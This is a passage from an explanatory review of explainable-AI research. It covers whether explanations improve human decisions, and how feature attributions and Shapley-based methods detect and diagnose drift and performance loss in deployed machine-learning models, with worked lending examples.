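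The factory results may be so strong because the explanation was easy to check. A worker could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product, while a fraud analyst who reads that the time since the last transaction raised the score has no such picture to consult. Heatmaps do not always help experts, though. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

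### Telling trust from better decisions

An experiment cannot detect over-reliance unless some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. In such a test, anything that persuades people to agree with the advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them judge the advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the danger as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of bad advice can lead people to trust it more than they should.

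Recording people's answers before they see the advice also helps, because researchers can then count how often a correct answer became wrong and how often a wrong one stayed wrong despite good advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) asked participants for their own answer first. Those who had spent longer on it were harder to persuade, while people who knew little about AI readily gave up correct answers for misleading suggestions. Many participants hardly looked at the explanations, so researchers who don't measure attention may conclude that an explanation failed when people hadn't read it.

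### From an afternoon to months of use

Most laboratory studies focus on over-reliance, but under-reliance can be the more serious problem at work. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a fashion company with employees who decide how many products to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, staff received recommendations from a simple weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and for the other half, they received recommendations from a machine learning model that they could not follow.

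The employees overruled the simple algorithm more often than the machine learning model, which led to more empty shelves and lower revenue when the two performed similarly. DeStefano and colleagues attribute this to "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people who could see how the algorithm worked invented reasons why it must be wrong this time. However, the experiment compared two different models, rather than the same model with and without an explanation. Employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine learning model, which probably made them more willing to accept it.

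People sometimes under-rely on a model for reasons that have little to do with understanding it. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, describes managers at the clothing chain Zara who ignored a system's price recommendations, sometimes more than half the time, and earned less revenue the more they deviated. The managers wanted to clear their stock, but the system was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale. A list of influential features would not have resolved that difference in goals. In a field experiment at a vending machine business, described in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi found that workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice but more willing when the algorithm used their own forecasts.

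Working conditions also differ from those in an experiment. One of the fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the study was much less stressful than real reviewing because they had fewer transactions to review in the time available. TreeSHAP added 16 seconds per case in that study, which would come to more than four hours over 1,000 cases. At work the analysts also receive regular feedback on their mistakes, and managers change their priorities with the season. The analysts might learn from that feedback which explanations to trust, or learn to skip them all.

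People who will have to defend a decision to a manager may follow a model to protect themselves from blame, or avoid following it so as not to look dependent. Researchers can build this accountability into an experiment. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied 450 workers hired to categorise images, and varied whether the evaluator who influenced their chances of further work could see how much they had relied on AI. A similar experiment could also vary the explanations.

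Studies that follow users for longer tend to measure trust. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) studied logistics experts' long-term work with an AI planning system. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), the experts came to trust the system over time although they recognised its imperfections. The 2026 paper argues that such research tracks people's reliance on AI but not whether they keep their own judgement. This matters because an expert whose judgement has faded cannot use an explanation to catch an error. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists as part of its evidence that long-term effects can differ from what users report early on.

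Two clinical projects came closer to testing explanations in use, though both were small. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed an image recognition system for 18 months but mainly studied the development team, and three clinicians tested the result. Zhongshan Hospital has used an insulin-dosing model with explanations since December 2022. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes an accompanying test in which eight clinicians worked on 40 patient records and improved slightly, but not significantly. A trial that gave half of a workforce explanations for six months and scored everyone's decisions would provide better evidence than any of these studies.

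### The case for explanations

The disappointing experiments tested only a few formats, so other kinds of explanation may still help. The fraud analysts saw lists of features, but they asked for evidence of how accurate an explanation had been on earlier transactions, and for a screen that put the important details in one place. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest trying counterfactuals and examples of similar cases. In one experiment in the medical imaging review, 118 people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two alternatives. But they were not medical experts, and measures of understanding and trust do not show whether they would have made better decisions.

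Training is another possible remedy. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), explanations improved HR managers' opinion of a recruitment system only if the managers already had at least moderate knowledge of AI. Cardiologists and other cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said that trust in a system came from being properly introduced to it and using it repeatedly. Both findings concern perceptions. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which analysts practise with each type of explanation and receive a performance review before measurements begin.

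Explanations may also be better suited to auditing a model than to helping with single decisions. The heatmaps in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did expose the bias, but a clinician looking at one patient could easily dismiss a highlighted bone as a quirk. An auditor comparing several hundred heatmaps, with no patient waiting, would see the same bones highlighted repeatedly. This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence, because none of the experiments above tested auditors. Auditing has also been studied less. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* (2026), a review of 219 papers, found far more work on monitoring and decision support than on auditing models before deployment.

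## Can explanations reveal that a deployed model has started to go wrong?

Six months after launch, a lender cannot yet tell how most of its new loans will turn out, but it can compare attributions for this month's applicants with last year's. Nobody has to read these attributions one by one, so the difficulties that doctors and fraud analysts have with single explanations matter less. The comparison is worth running only if it reveals faults that simpler monitors miss. *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle* found that researchers had not done enough to check whether explanation methods are reliable, which is a reason for caution.

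### What ordinary monitors measure

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitoring service on Amazon's machine learning platform. The service has separate monitors for inputs, accuracy, bias and feature attributions.

The accuracy monitor compares predictions with true outcomes. The customer attaches an identifier to each request and later uploads the outcome under the same identifier. Comparing the two is the only direct way to find out whether the model is right, but it works only once the outcomes arrive.

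An input monitor compares each feature in recent data with the same feature in the training data. It is good at finding broken data pipelines, for example when somebody switches a measurement from feet to inches. Nigenda and colleagues describe a financial institution that made the age question on its loan applications optional, after which the monitoring service reported the missing values. But an input monitor takes no account of the model, so it can raise an alarm over a feature the model does not use. If it tests one feature at a time, it also misses changes in the relationship between features. For example, high earners might start missing payments as often as everyone else while the overall distributions of income and missed payments stay the same.

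An output monitor compares the distribution of scores or decisions. It ignores irrelevant features, but it misses changes that cancel each other out.

Many monitors use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Nigenda and colleagues therefore test whether the gap exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

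### Two shifts worked by hand

Take a model with three features:

$$f=x_1+x_2+0\times x_3$$

In the reference data, the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The short formula for linear models multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between its value and its background mean, which gives attributions of *x*₁, *x*₂ and 0.

Suppose *x*₁ rises by 1 for everyone and *x*₂ falls by 1. The outputs stay the same, but the average attribution for *x*₁ goes from 0 to 1 and the average for *x*₂ goes from 0 to −1. Something similar would happen at the lender if the average income rose by 15,000 and the average number of missed payments rose by one. The average score would stay at 8.5, but income would now contribute +3 on average and missed payments −3.

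Now suppose that only *x*₃ rises by 1. The inputs have changed, but the outputs and attributions have not.

| Change | Input monitor | Output monitor | Attribution monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ up, *x*₂ down | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Only *x*₃ up | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Only the attribution monitor distinguishes changes that affect how the model reaches its outputs from changes that do not. It does not show whether the model has gone wrong. If the true outcome still depends on *x*₁ + *x*₂, the model is as accurate as before, and the change that triggered the alarm in the first row is harmless.

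### Training a classifier to tell old explanations from new ones

Both examples follow cases in the work of Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*. They define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's attributions on its training data and the distribution on new data. Their method for detecting it needs no outcomes:

1. Train the model as usual and set aside validation data from the same source.
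2. Compute attributions for the validation cases. Using these instead of the training cases guards against overfitting.
3. Compute attributions for the new cases with the same model.
4. Label the validation attributions 0 and the new ones 1, and train a second model, the detector, to predict the label from the attributions alone.
5. Test the detector on attributions held back from its training, and calculate its AUC (area under the curve).

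The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen validation case. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the two groups completely. A measured AUC will differ slightly from 0.5 by chance alone, so the operator needs to know how much it varies when nothing has changed.

When *x*₁ rises and *x*₂ falls, the best detector scores each case by its attribution for *x*₁ minus its attribution for *x*₂. This score averages 0 in the reference data and 2 in the new data, with a variance of 2 in both, which gives

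$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-0}{\sqrt{2+2}}\right)=\Phi(1)\approx 0.84$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When only *x*₃ moves, the AUC is 0.5. If the detector is a logistic regression, its weights also indicate which features' attributions have shifted. The lender can run all this on a sample of each month's cases, so it avoids much of the cost of explaining every decision.

Mougan and colleagues compared the detector with seven other monitors. In one test on synthetic data, the outcome was *x*₁ × *x*₂ + *x*₃, and they gradually increased the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂ without changing either feature's own distribution. In another, they trained a model to predict income from US census data on white people only, then gradually added people from another ethnic group, without giving the model anyone's ethnicity. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's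 reading and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns are for two kinds of income model.

| Monitor | Changing correlation | New group, boosted trees | New group, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distance between outputs (Wasserstein) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on outputs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| KS test on outputs | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
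| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ranking of attributions | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The classifier on attributions did well throughout, while the KS test on inputs was excellent at one task and useless at the other. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution of outputs must move to match another, was nearly as good as the classifier and needs no attributions. A team that only wants an alarm could reasonably start with it. Attributions are worth computing mainly because they show which features are involved.

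Operators would also want to know how early each monitor gives a usable warning and how often it gives a false one, which these correlations don't measure. No single AUC works as an alarm level in every case. On the income data, the same kind of shift gave AUCs from 0.52 to about 0.63, depending on the type of model and detector. Decision trees only one or two questions deep hardly reacted to the shift, while deeper ones did.

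In a further experiment, on real differences between places and years, Mougan and colleagues trained an income model on Californians in 2014 and applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Attributions for California in 2018 were the closest to the reference and those for Puerto Rico were the furthest, mostly because of place of birth. In a preprint version of the paper, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) had done the same with a model that predicts whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes. Puerto Rico again stood out, but this time citizenship status was the most important feature. An input monitor could not have found this difference between the two models, since it takes no account of either.

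The claims for the method have become more modest. The abstract of an early workshop paper, also titled *Explanation Shift*, presented it as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance. The 2025 paper claims that the method detects changes in how the model and the data interact, and states that it cannot predict a fall in performance.

### Comparing rankings

Amazon's attribution monitor is simpler. It ranks the features by their attribution scores in the training data, ranks them again using recent data, and compares the two lists. The comparison uses normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that gives the most weight to the top of a list:

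$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the feature in place *i* of the training ranking, *f′*ᵢ is the feature in place *i* of the new ranking, and *a* is a feature's score in the training data. The result is 1 if the order has not changed, and the service automatically raises an alert when the result falls below 0.9.

For a model whose three features have training scores of 6, 3 and 1, the possible results include these:

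| New order | NDCG | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | No |
| Second and third swap | 0.97 | No |
| First and second swap | 0.87 | Yes |
| Completely reversed | 0.70 | Yes |

NDCG sensibly gives more weight to swaps near the top of the ranking, which usually matter more. But it uses only the order of the new scores, so the second feature's score could rise from 3 to 5.9, almost doubling its influence, and the NDCG would still be 1.

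The ranking also does not reflect the shift in which *x*₁ rises and *x*₂ falls. A feature's overall score is often the mean absolute value of its attributions. This rises from 0.80 to 1.17 for both features, so they remain tied and the NDCG stays at 1, even though a classifier could reach an AUC of 0.84 on the same attributions.

Nigenda and colleagues say that attribution drift can provide an early signal of falling accuracy. However, their quantitative evaluations cover the timing of retraining and the load that data collection puts on a server, and their case study covers the bias monitor. The comparison by Mougan and colleagues is more informative about how well the ranking works. The ranking followed the shift less closely than the attribution classifier did in every test. It may still be useful as a rough check, since comparing a single number with a fixed threshold is easy to do and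 to explain to a manager.

### Raising an alarm if any of several monitors does

Since every monitor misses something, an organisation can run several together. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, propose a Framework for Model Monitoring and Observability that combines four components:

- TreeSHAP attributions, averaged over many cases to rank the features.
- A global surrogate, which is a small decision tree trained to imitate the whole model. Its most important features provide a second ranking.
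- A domain classifier, which tries to tell old inputs from new ones, much as the detector of Mougan and colleagues does with attributions.
- Confidence-based performance estimation, which uses the model's own probabilities. If a model gives a 90% probability to each of 100 predictions, and its probabilities are reliable, about 90 of the predictions should be correct.

The framework compares the rankings with two measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two top-five lists share four features, the similarity is 4/6, or 67%. Rank agreement is the share of places in the list that hold the same feature as before. The framework recommends an audit if either measure falls below a chosen threshold, if the domain classifier detects drift, or if the estimated performance falls too far.

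Zafar and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on four public datasets and one synthetic one. They changed the test data by adding random noise, or by rescaling and shifting the features. They also tested one natural change by training on household spending data from 2017 to 2019 and testing on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The table gives some of the results for random forests. AUC measures the model's own performance, as a percentage.

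| Data | Change | AUC before | AUC after | Top three features still in top three | Still in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Noise | 87.0 | 87.0 | 3 | 3 |
| German credit | Noise | 75.7 | 75.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Household spending | The year 2020 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Rescaling | 70.8 | 70.7 | 3 | 1 |
| Crime by community | Rescaling | 90.2 | 81.1 | 1 | 0 |
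| Synthetic | Rescaling | 94.7 | 90.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Synthetic | Noise | 94.7 | 84.6 | 3 | 3 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that attributions can look reassuringly stable while a model deteriorates. The last row is good evidence, because the model lost ten points while even its top five features stayed in the same order. The first two rows are weaker evidence. They count as drift that TreeSHAP failed to detect, but the drift did no measurable harm, so an operator might not want to be alerted to it.

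The paper explains the stability by the fact that local methods examine altered copies of each case. LIME does this, but TreeSHAP works from the structure of the trees. A likelier reason is that averaging the attributions and keeping only the order of the top few discards most of the information. In the worked example, adding noise to both *x*₁ and *x*₂ spreads out their attributions equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A flexible detector working on the full attributions could pick up the wider spread, but a logistic regression could not, because it responds mainly to changes in averages.

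The noise also makes these tests differ from ordinary data drift, because it changes the recorded inputs but not the true outcomes, and so changes the relation between them. It is as if the lender had written down the wrong incomes for people who then repaid exactly as before.

The framework recommended an audit in all 22 combinations of data, change and model that the paper reports, including the German credit model in the table, whose performance did not change. There was no test without drift, so the results don't show how often the framework would raise a false alarm. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on catching true problems and that false alarms could tire the people who receive them. The surrogate is a particular concern because small decision trees can change considerably between samples. Fitting the surrogate to two random halves of the original data would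 show how much of the change was due to drift.

The paper's most worrying fairness example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. When Zafar and colleagues introduced strong drift into age and race, the false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group. Age was not among the top five attributions before or after the drift. But they could calculate these rates only because they already knew the outcomes, and the framework does not use the rates as a live signal.

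A much simpler monitor that counts how many people the model flags in each group would probably have detected this problem, without needing outcomes or explanations. Accuracy in the protected group fell by only about four points, so the model must have been flagging many more of the people who reoffended as well as many more of those who did not.

### Concept drift with unchanged inputs

The calculation of an attribution uses the model, the case and the background data, but not the true outcome. If the model and the background data stay fixed and the same kinds of cases keep arriving, the distribution of attributions cannot change, even if the outcomes do.

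Suppose interest rates rise and the share of borrowers who default at a score of 5 goes from 4% to 12%, while the mix of applicants stays the same. The inputs, outputs and attributions all look normal, but the lender is losing money. This is pure concept drift, and none of the monitors described above can detect it without data on outcomes. Confidence-based estimation fails too, because it relies on the model's probabilities, which haven't changed and are now wrong.

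Mougan and colleagues demonstrate this limit with a linear model. They also cite proofs that no method can reliably estimate a model's accuracy on new data without either outcomes or assumptions about the kind of shift. In a mortgage example from Nigenda and colleagues, borrowers could afford larger loans after interest rates fell, and a model trained before the fall rejected too many of them. The accuracy monitor detected the problem, so it must have had data on outcomes.

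A rise in interest rates may also change who applies for a loan, and an attribution monitor can detect that change. But the size of the alarm would depend on how much the applicants had changed, not on how many more of them were defaulting, so a lender using it to detect rising defaults would be relying on luck.

Attributions can help again once outcomes arrive, because the lender can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with the old model's for the same applicants. Mougan and colleagues tried this with an outcome that changed from *x*₁² × *x*₂ to *x*₁ × *x*₂². The distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions looked the same before and after, but the two models' attributions differed. A lender that has outcomes can also measure the old model's accuracy directly, but comparing attributions is useful for finding which relationship has changed. *Explaining Concept Shift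 with Interpretable Feature Attribution* addresses this problem by tracing lost performance to a small set of features.

Retraining produces the opposite situation, in which the attributions change although the applicants have not. If retraining moves the lender's weight on missed payments from −3 to −4, the contribution of two missed payments goes from −4.5 to −6. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) measures such differences by subtracting the old model's attributions from the new one's for the same cases and baseline. It makes 45 comparisons using five types of model. Changing only how a nearest-neighbour model searches its data left the ten most important features unchanged, while allowing deeper trees in a boosted model for breast cancer shifted a lot of weight between features. A lender that retrains monthly therefore has to recompute its reference attributions with every new model,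 or its monitor will report each retraining as drift.

### Baselines, correlated features and false alarms

The background data can hide a real shift or create a false one. Suppose the lender recomputes the background means from each month's applicants. For a linear model, each feature's average contribution is its weight times the difference between that month's mean and the background mean. These two means are now equal, so the average contribution is always zero, and the averages would not show the rise in *x*₁ or the fall in *x*₂. If the lender instead updates the background data for new cases but keeps the old attributions as its reference, the monitor may raise an alarm about a change the lender itself made. Using one fixed background for monitoring avoids both problems, even if the lender uses a more recent one in its letters to applicants.

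The reference period also matters. A retailer that compares December with an average month will get an alarm every year. Comparing December with the previous December would be better, if the same model was in use or the retailer can recompute the old attributions.

With correlated features, the choice between the interventional and observational versions of SHAP affects what a monitor can detect. Take a model that uses only *x*₁, and an unused feature *x*₃ that has a correlation of ρ with it. If both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and are normally distributed, the observational attributions are

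$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_3,\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac{1}{2}\rho x_3$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a rise of 1 in *x*₃ raises its attribution by 0.4 and lowers that of *x*₁ by 0.4, even though the model ignores *x*₃ and its outputs have not changed. The monitor then raises the kind of false alarm that attributions were supposed to prevent. The interventional version avoids this by giving *x*₃ an attribution of zero.

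But the interventional version can miss a change in the correlation between two features. In a linear model, each attribution depends only on that feature's value and background mean, so such a change leaves each feature's attributions, taken separately, the same. Mougan and colleagues show that the observational version does react to this change in a linear model, if the calculation uses the new correlation. They also tested a non-linear model of *x*₁ × *x*₂, in which raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 clearly changed the attributions but not the distribution of either input. However, with independent features that average zero, each feature receives half of the product, so the attributions changed because the outputs had. Output monitors also detect this shift, as the paper's own comparison of methods indicates.

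Frequent checking adds more false alarms. Amazon's service analyses data in hourly batches. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, running it every hour produces about 1.2 false alarms a day, and running it separately on 20 features produces about 24. Combining monitors has a similar effect. With four independent signals that each have a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that at least one goes off is

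$$1-0.95^4\approx 18.5\%$$

The signals in a real system are not independent, so the true number of false alarms could be lower, but a rule that responds to any one signal will always have at least as many as the signal that produces the most. Requiring two signals to occur together, or one signal to persist for several days, would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

Larger samples help too. In a case study by Nigenda and colleagues, the bias monitor was right almost every time with about 2,000 cases. With about 200, it was right more than 80% of the time when bias was either high or absent. They chose 200 as the standard sample, a reasonable compromise for a busy service, but one that could still mean frequent false alarms.

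A lender that receives an alarm has to decide what to do before it knows the loan outcomes. Retraining immediately is risky, because the shift may be harmless and the lender has no new outcomes to train on. A better first step is to check the data pipeline for the features that the detector flags. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) can narrow the search further by attributing a change in the average prediction to particular subgroups, such as employed people on low incomes. The lender could then look at that subgroup's early repayments, which arrive within weeks, instead of waiting a year for the loans to finish.

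## Can explanations show why a deployed model's performance changed?

Suppose that after a year, the lender's finished loans show that its model was right in only 76% of cases, down from 90% the year before. A monitor might have detected a change earlier, but it would not have shown how much of the drop came from new kinds of applicants, how much from higher interest rates and how much from a fault in the payment records. Performance attribution divides a change in performance among its causes, which matters because different causes need different repairs.

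| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty measurement | The payment feed counts every missed payment twice | Fix the feed |
| A different mix of familiar applicants | More low earners apply | Retrain on the old loans, giving low earners more weight |
| A new relation between inputs and outcome | Interest rates rise | Collect new outcomes, then retrain or recalibrate |
| Applicants unlike any in the old data | The lender starts lending to students | Stop using the model for them until outcomes exist |

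Retraining is the wrong response to the faulty feed, because a model retrained on doubled counts might seem to work but would fail again when somebody fixed the feed.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, give a similar example from medicine. A model that predicts hospital readmission does worse on heart failure patients than on patients in general, and the two groups have different rates of certain diagnoses. Retraining may help if heart failure patients actually have these conditions more often, but if staff record the conditions differently, changing how they record them may work better.

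### Dividing a loss of 14 points

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to divide a performance change among parts of the process that generates the data, instead of among features. The simplest version has two parts: the distribution of the inputs, P(X), and the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X). The value of a group of parts is the change in performance when only those parts shift.

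| What has shifted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Inputs only | 0.86 |
| Relation only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.76 |

The input shift lowers performance by 0.04 if it comes first and 0.08 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.06. The shift in the relation lowers performance by 0.06 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its share is 0.08. The two shares add up to the total drop of 0.14.

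The lender observes only the 0.90 and the 0.76. It has to estimate the other two figures, which it can do by reweighting its loans. Suppose the records look like this:

| Borrowers | Share before | Share after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners | 20% | 40% | 74% | 52% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 60% | 94% | 92% |

To isolate the effect of the input shift, the lender counts each old loan to a low earner twice and every other old loan as three-quarters of a loan, which gives an accuracy of 0.4 × 0.74 + 0.6 × 0.94 = 0.86. To isolate the effect of the changed relation, it combines the new accuracies with the old shares, which gives 0.84. Real data have too many combinations of features for such a table, so Zhang and colleagues train classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and derive the weights from the classifiers' outputs.

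Separately, the two shifts would lower accuracy by 0.04 and 0.06, which leaves 0.04 of the loss unaccounted for. This remainder arises because the group that grew is also the group on which the model became much worse, and the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two shifts. A shift's share is therefore not the amount of accuracy that fixing it would recover. If the lender retrained the model and fully restored the old accuracy in both groups, overall accuracy would rise from 0.76 to 0.86, a gain of 0.10 rather than the 0.08 that the Shapley calculation assigns to that shift.

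Feng and colleagues measure the input shift first and then the change in the relation among the new population. On the lender's figures, their approach would attribute 0.04 to the input shift and 0.10 to the changed relation. Both ways of dividing the performance change are correct, but a lender that switched tools could mistakenly think the cause had changed.

### What the division assumes

Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that the analyst knows the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and has data on every variable in it. The second is that the parts of the process shift independently. The third is that whatever occurs in the new data also occurs in the old, because reweighting the old data cannot make up for missing cases. If the old records contain no students, the lender cannot estimate how the old relation would have applied to them.

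The causal graph matters because the same loss can have different explanations. Zhang and colleagues consider a model that predicts *Y* as φ times *X*. In one version of the world *X* causes *Y*, and the average of *X* moves from μ₁ to μ₂. In the other *Y* causes *X*, and the average of *Y* moves by the same amount. The model's mean squared error changes by

$$(1-\varphi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

in both versions, but the blame belongs to *X* in one and to *Y* in the other. Data from ordinary use cannot in general settle which way the arrow points, so somebody has to know. In a test where only the relation had changed, the correct graph assigned nothing to the inputs, while a graph with the arrow reversed spread the loss over both parts.

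In their most useful experiment, they trained a model on intensive care records to predict deaths in four Midwestern hospitals, then tested it on 250 patients from four Southern ones. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew the two groups differed in age. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was worse by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this to age. They then added older Midwestern patients to the training data. The gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%, and the new model did better than models trained on both regions together or on the few Southern patients alone.

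Feng and colleagues' method requires less causal knowledge. The analyst only has to divide the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and remaining variables, such as diagnoses. The method estimates how well a shift in each remaining variable accounts for where performance changed. It also gives confidence intervals, which matter when only a few hundred new outcomes are available.

### Estimating the loss before outcomes arrive

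Both methods need outcomes for the new cases, which a lender may not have for a year. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, propose explanatory performance estimation (XPE), which does without them. The same six researchers had presented an earlier version in a 2023 workshop paper with Koebler as first author. The method has four steps:

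1. Pair new cases with old ones so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. This is a standard problem called optimal transport.
2. Copy the old case's outcome to the new case.
3. Compare the model's output for the new case with the copied outcome, which gives an estimated loss.
4. Put some of the old case's feature values back into the new case, recalculate the loss, and repeat for different groups of features. Shapley values then divide the change in loss among the features.

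The scoring formula from before is 2 × income − 3 × missed payments, with income in tens of thousands and an approval threshold of 5. A new applicant with an income of 55,000 and three missed payments scores 2, so the lender refuses her. Her closest match among the old cases earned 60,000, had one missed payment, scored 9 and repaid. If she would have repaid too, the refusal is a mistake. Changing only her income to match the old case raises her score to 3, which is still too low, while changing only her missed payments raises it to 8, which is enough for approval. The change in missed payments therefore accounts for the whole estimated loss, and the lender should look at the payment feed.

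The method relies on the assumption that the shift changes the inputs but leaves the outcome as it was. Decker and colleagues call such a shift approximately label-preserving. If the probabilities of the outcomes for a case and its shifted version never differ by more than ε, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

$$|\text{true loss}-\text{estimated loss}|\le 2\varepsilon$$

The assumption is reasonable for a dirty camera lens, because the dirt doesn't change what is in front of the camera, but not for a rise in interest rates, which can change borrowers' risk of default. If that risk goes from 4% to 12% for some borrowers, ε is at least 0.08 and the bound on the error is at least 0.16, which is more than the whole loss in the earlier example. The bound also assumes the pairing is correct, and a poor match adds further error.

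A real change in who applies can break the assumption too. If the method copies a richer applicant's outcome to a poorer one, it treats them as equally likely to repay, even though income may affect repayment. XPE is therefore best at explaining measurement faults. For models that output probabilities, Decker and colleagues also offer a variant that uses the model's uncertainty instead of the estimated loss. This variant needs no copied outcomes, but it can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence.

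They compared XPE with two simpler methods. One compares the ordinary attributions of the paired cases, and the other keeps only the ordinary attributions for features that have drifted. For the image tests, they added faults such as fog or stray lines to 500 pictures from each dataset, so they also had the undamaged versions. The table shows the correlation between the attributions for groups of pixels and the performance regained by restoring those pixels.

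| Images and fault | XPE | Difference in attributions | Attributions of drifted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, zigzag line | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Clothing, fog | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chest X-rays, scattered noise | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Chest X-rays, fog | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

XPE was clearly better at locating the damage but less reliable as a guide to repair. In another test, removing the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked highest in each image and retraining the model left 20% of the loss for clothing but 96% for chest X-rays.

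XPE's attributions also made sense for a speech model trained only on men. As the share of women in the test data rose, a larger share of the attributions fell on the pitch ranges that distinguish men's voices from women's.

The results were much weaker for tabular data, the kind a lender has. Decker and colleagues took four datasets and two types of model, deleted a quarter of the values in one column, and filled the gaps with the average. The correlation between XPE's attribution and the real change in loss was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight combinations, and 0.43 in the other. XPE beat both simpler methods every time, but a correlation of 0.05 is little use for deciding what to fix.

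### Explaining a change in the predictions

A lender may also want to know why its approval rate has changed, and it can investigate this without data on loan outcomes. ShapShift, a method by Bewley and colleagues, attributes such changes to subgroups, treating the questions in a decision tree as the causes.

Suppose a decision tree predicts 0.2 for people without a job, 0.4 for employed people on low incomes and 0.9 for other employed people. The employed share of applicants rises from 50% to 70%, and the share of low earners among the employed falls from 50% to 30%. The average prediction rises from 0.425 to 0.585. Changing employment alone would give 0.515, and changing incomes alone would give 0.475. If we average over the two orders in which the changes can be made, employment contributes 0.10 of the increase and incomes contribute 0.06.

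For a single tree, these contributions always explain the whole change. For a larger model, ShapShift uses one tree from the model or a small tree grown to imitate it, and reports the part of the change that the tree doesn't explain. On a diabetes dataset, that part was 73% of the change with an ordinary imitation tree and 8.1% with one that Bewley and colleagues grew for this purpose.

The researchers tested ShapShift on 250 shifts between US states and years in census data, with five prediction tasks. On average, it left less than 6% of the change unexplained for every type of model. For neural networks, they compared it with two methods they had adapted from earlier work on optimal transport. The median correlation between the attributions and the effect of changing each factor separately was 0.998 for ShapShift and 0.875 and 0.755 for the other two.

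The comparison somewhat favors ShapShift. The test reweighted the data to change one subgroup's share at a time, which is much the same operation ShapShift uses to produce its attributions. The test also used models trained on data from both sides of the shift, whereas a deployed model is trained only on the old data.

A subgroup explanation can also leave the cause of a change unknown. In a breast cancer example, predicted malignancy fell mainly because more cases had low readings for one feature of the cell nucleus. Bewley and colleagues say this could reflect a biological difference or a change in testing, and their method cannot distinguish between the two.

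### Looking for the feature that changed first

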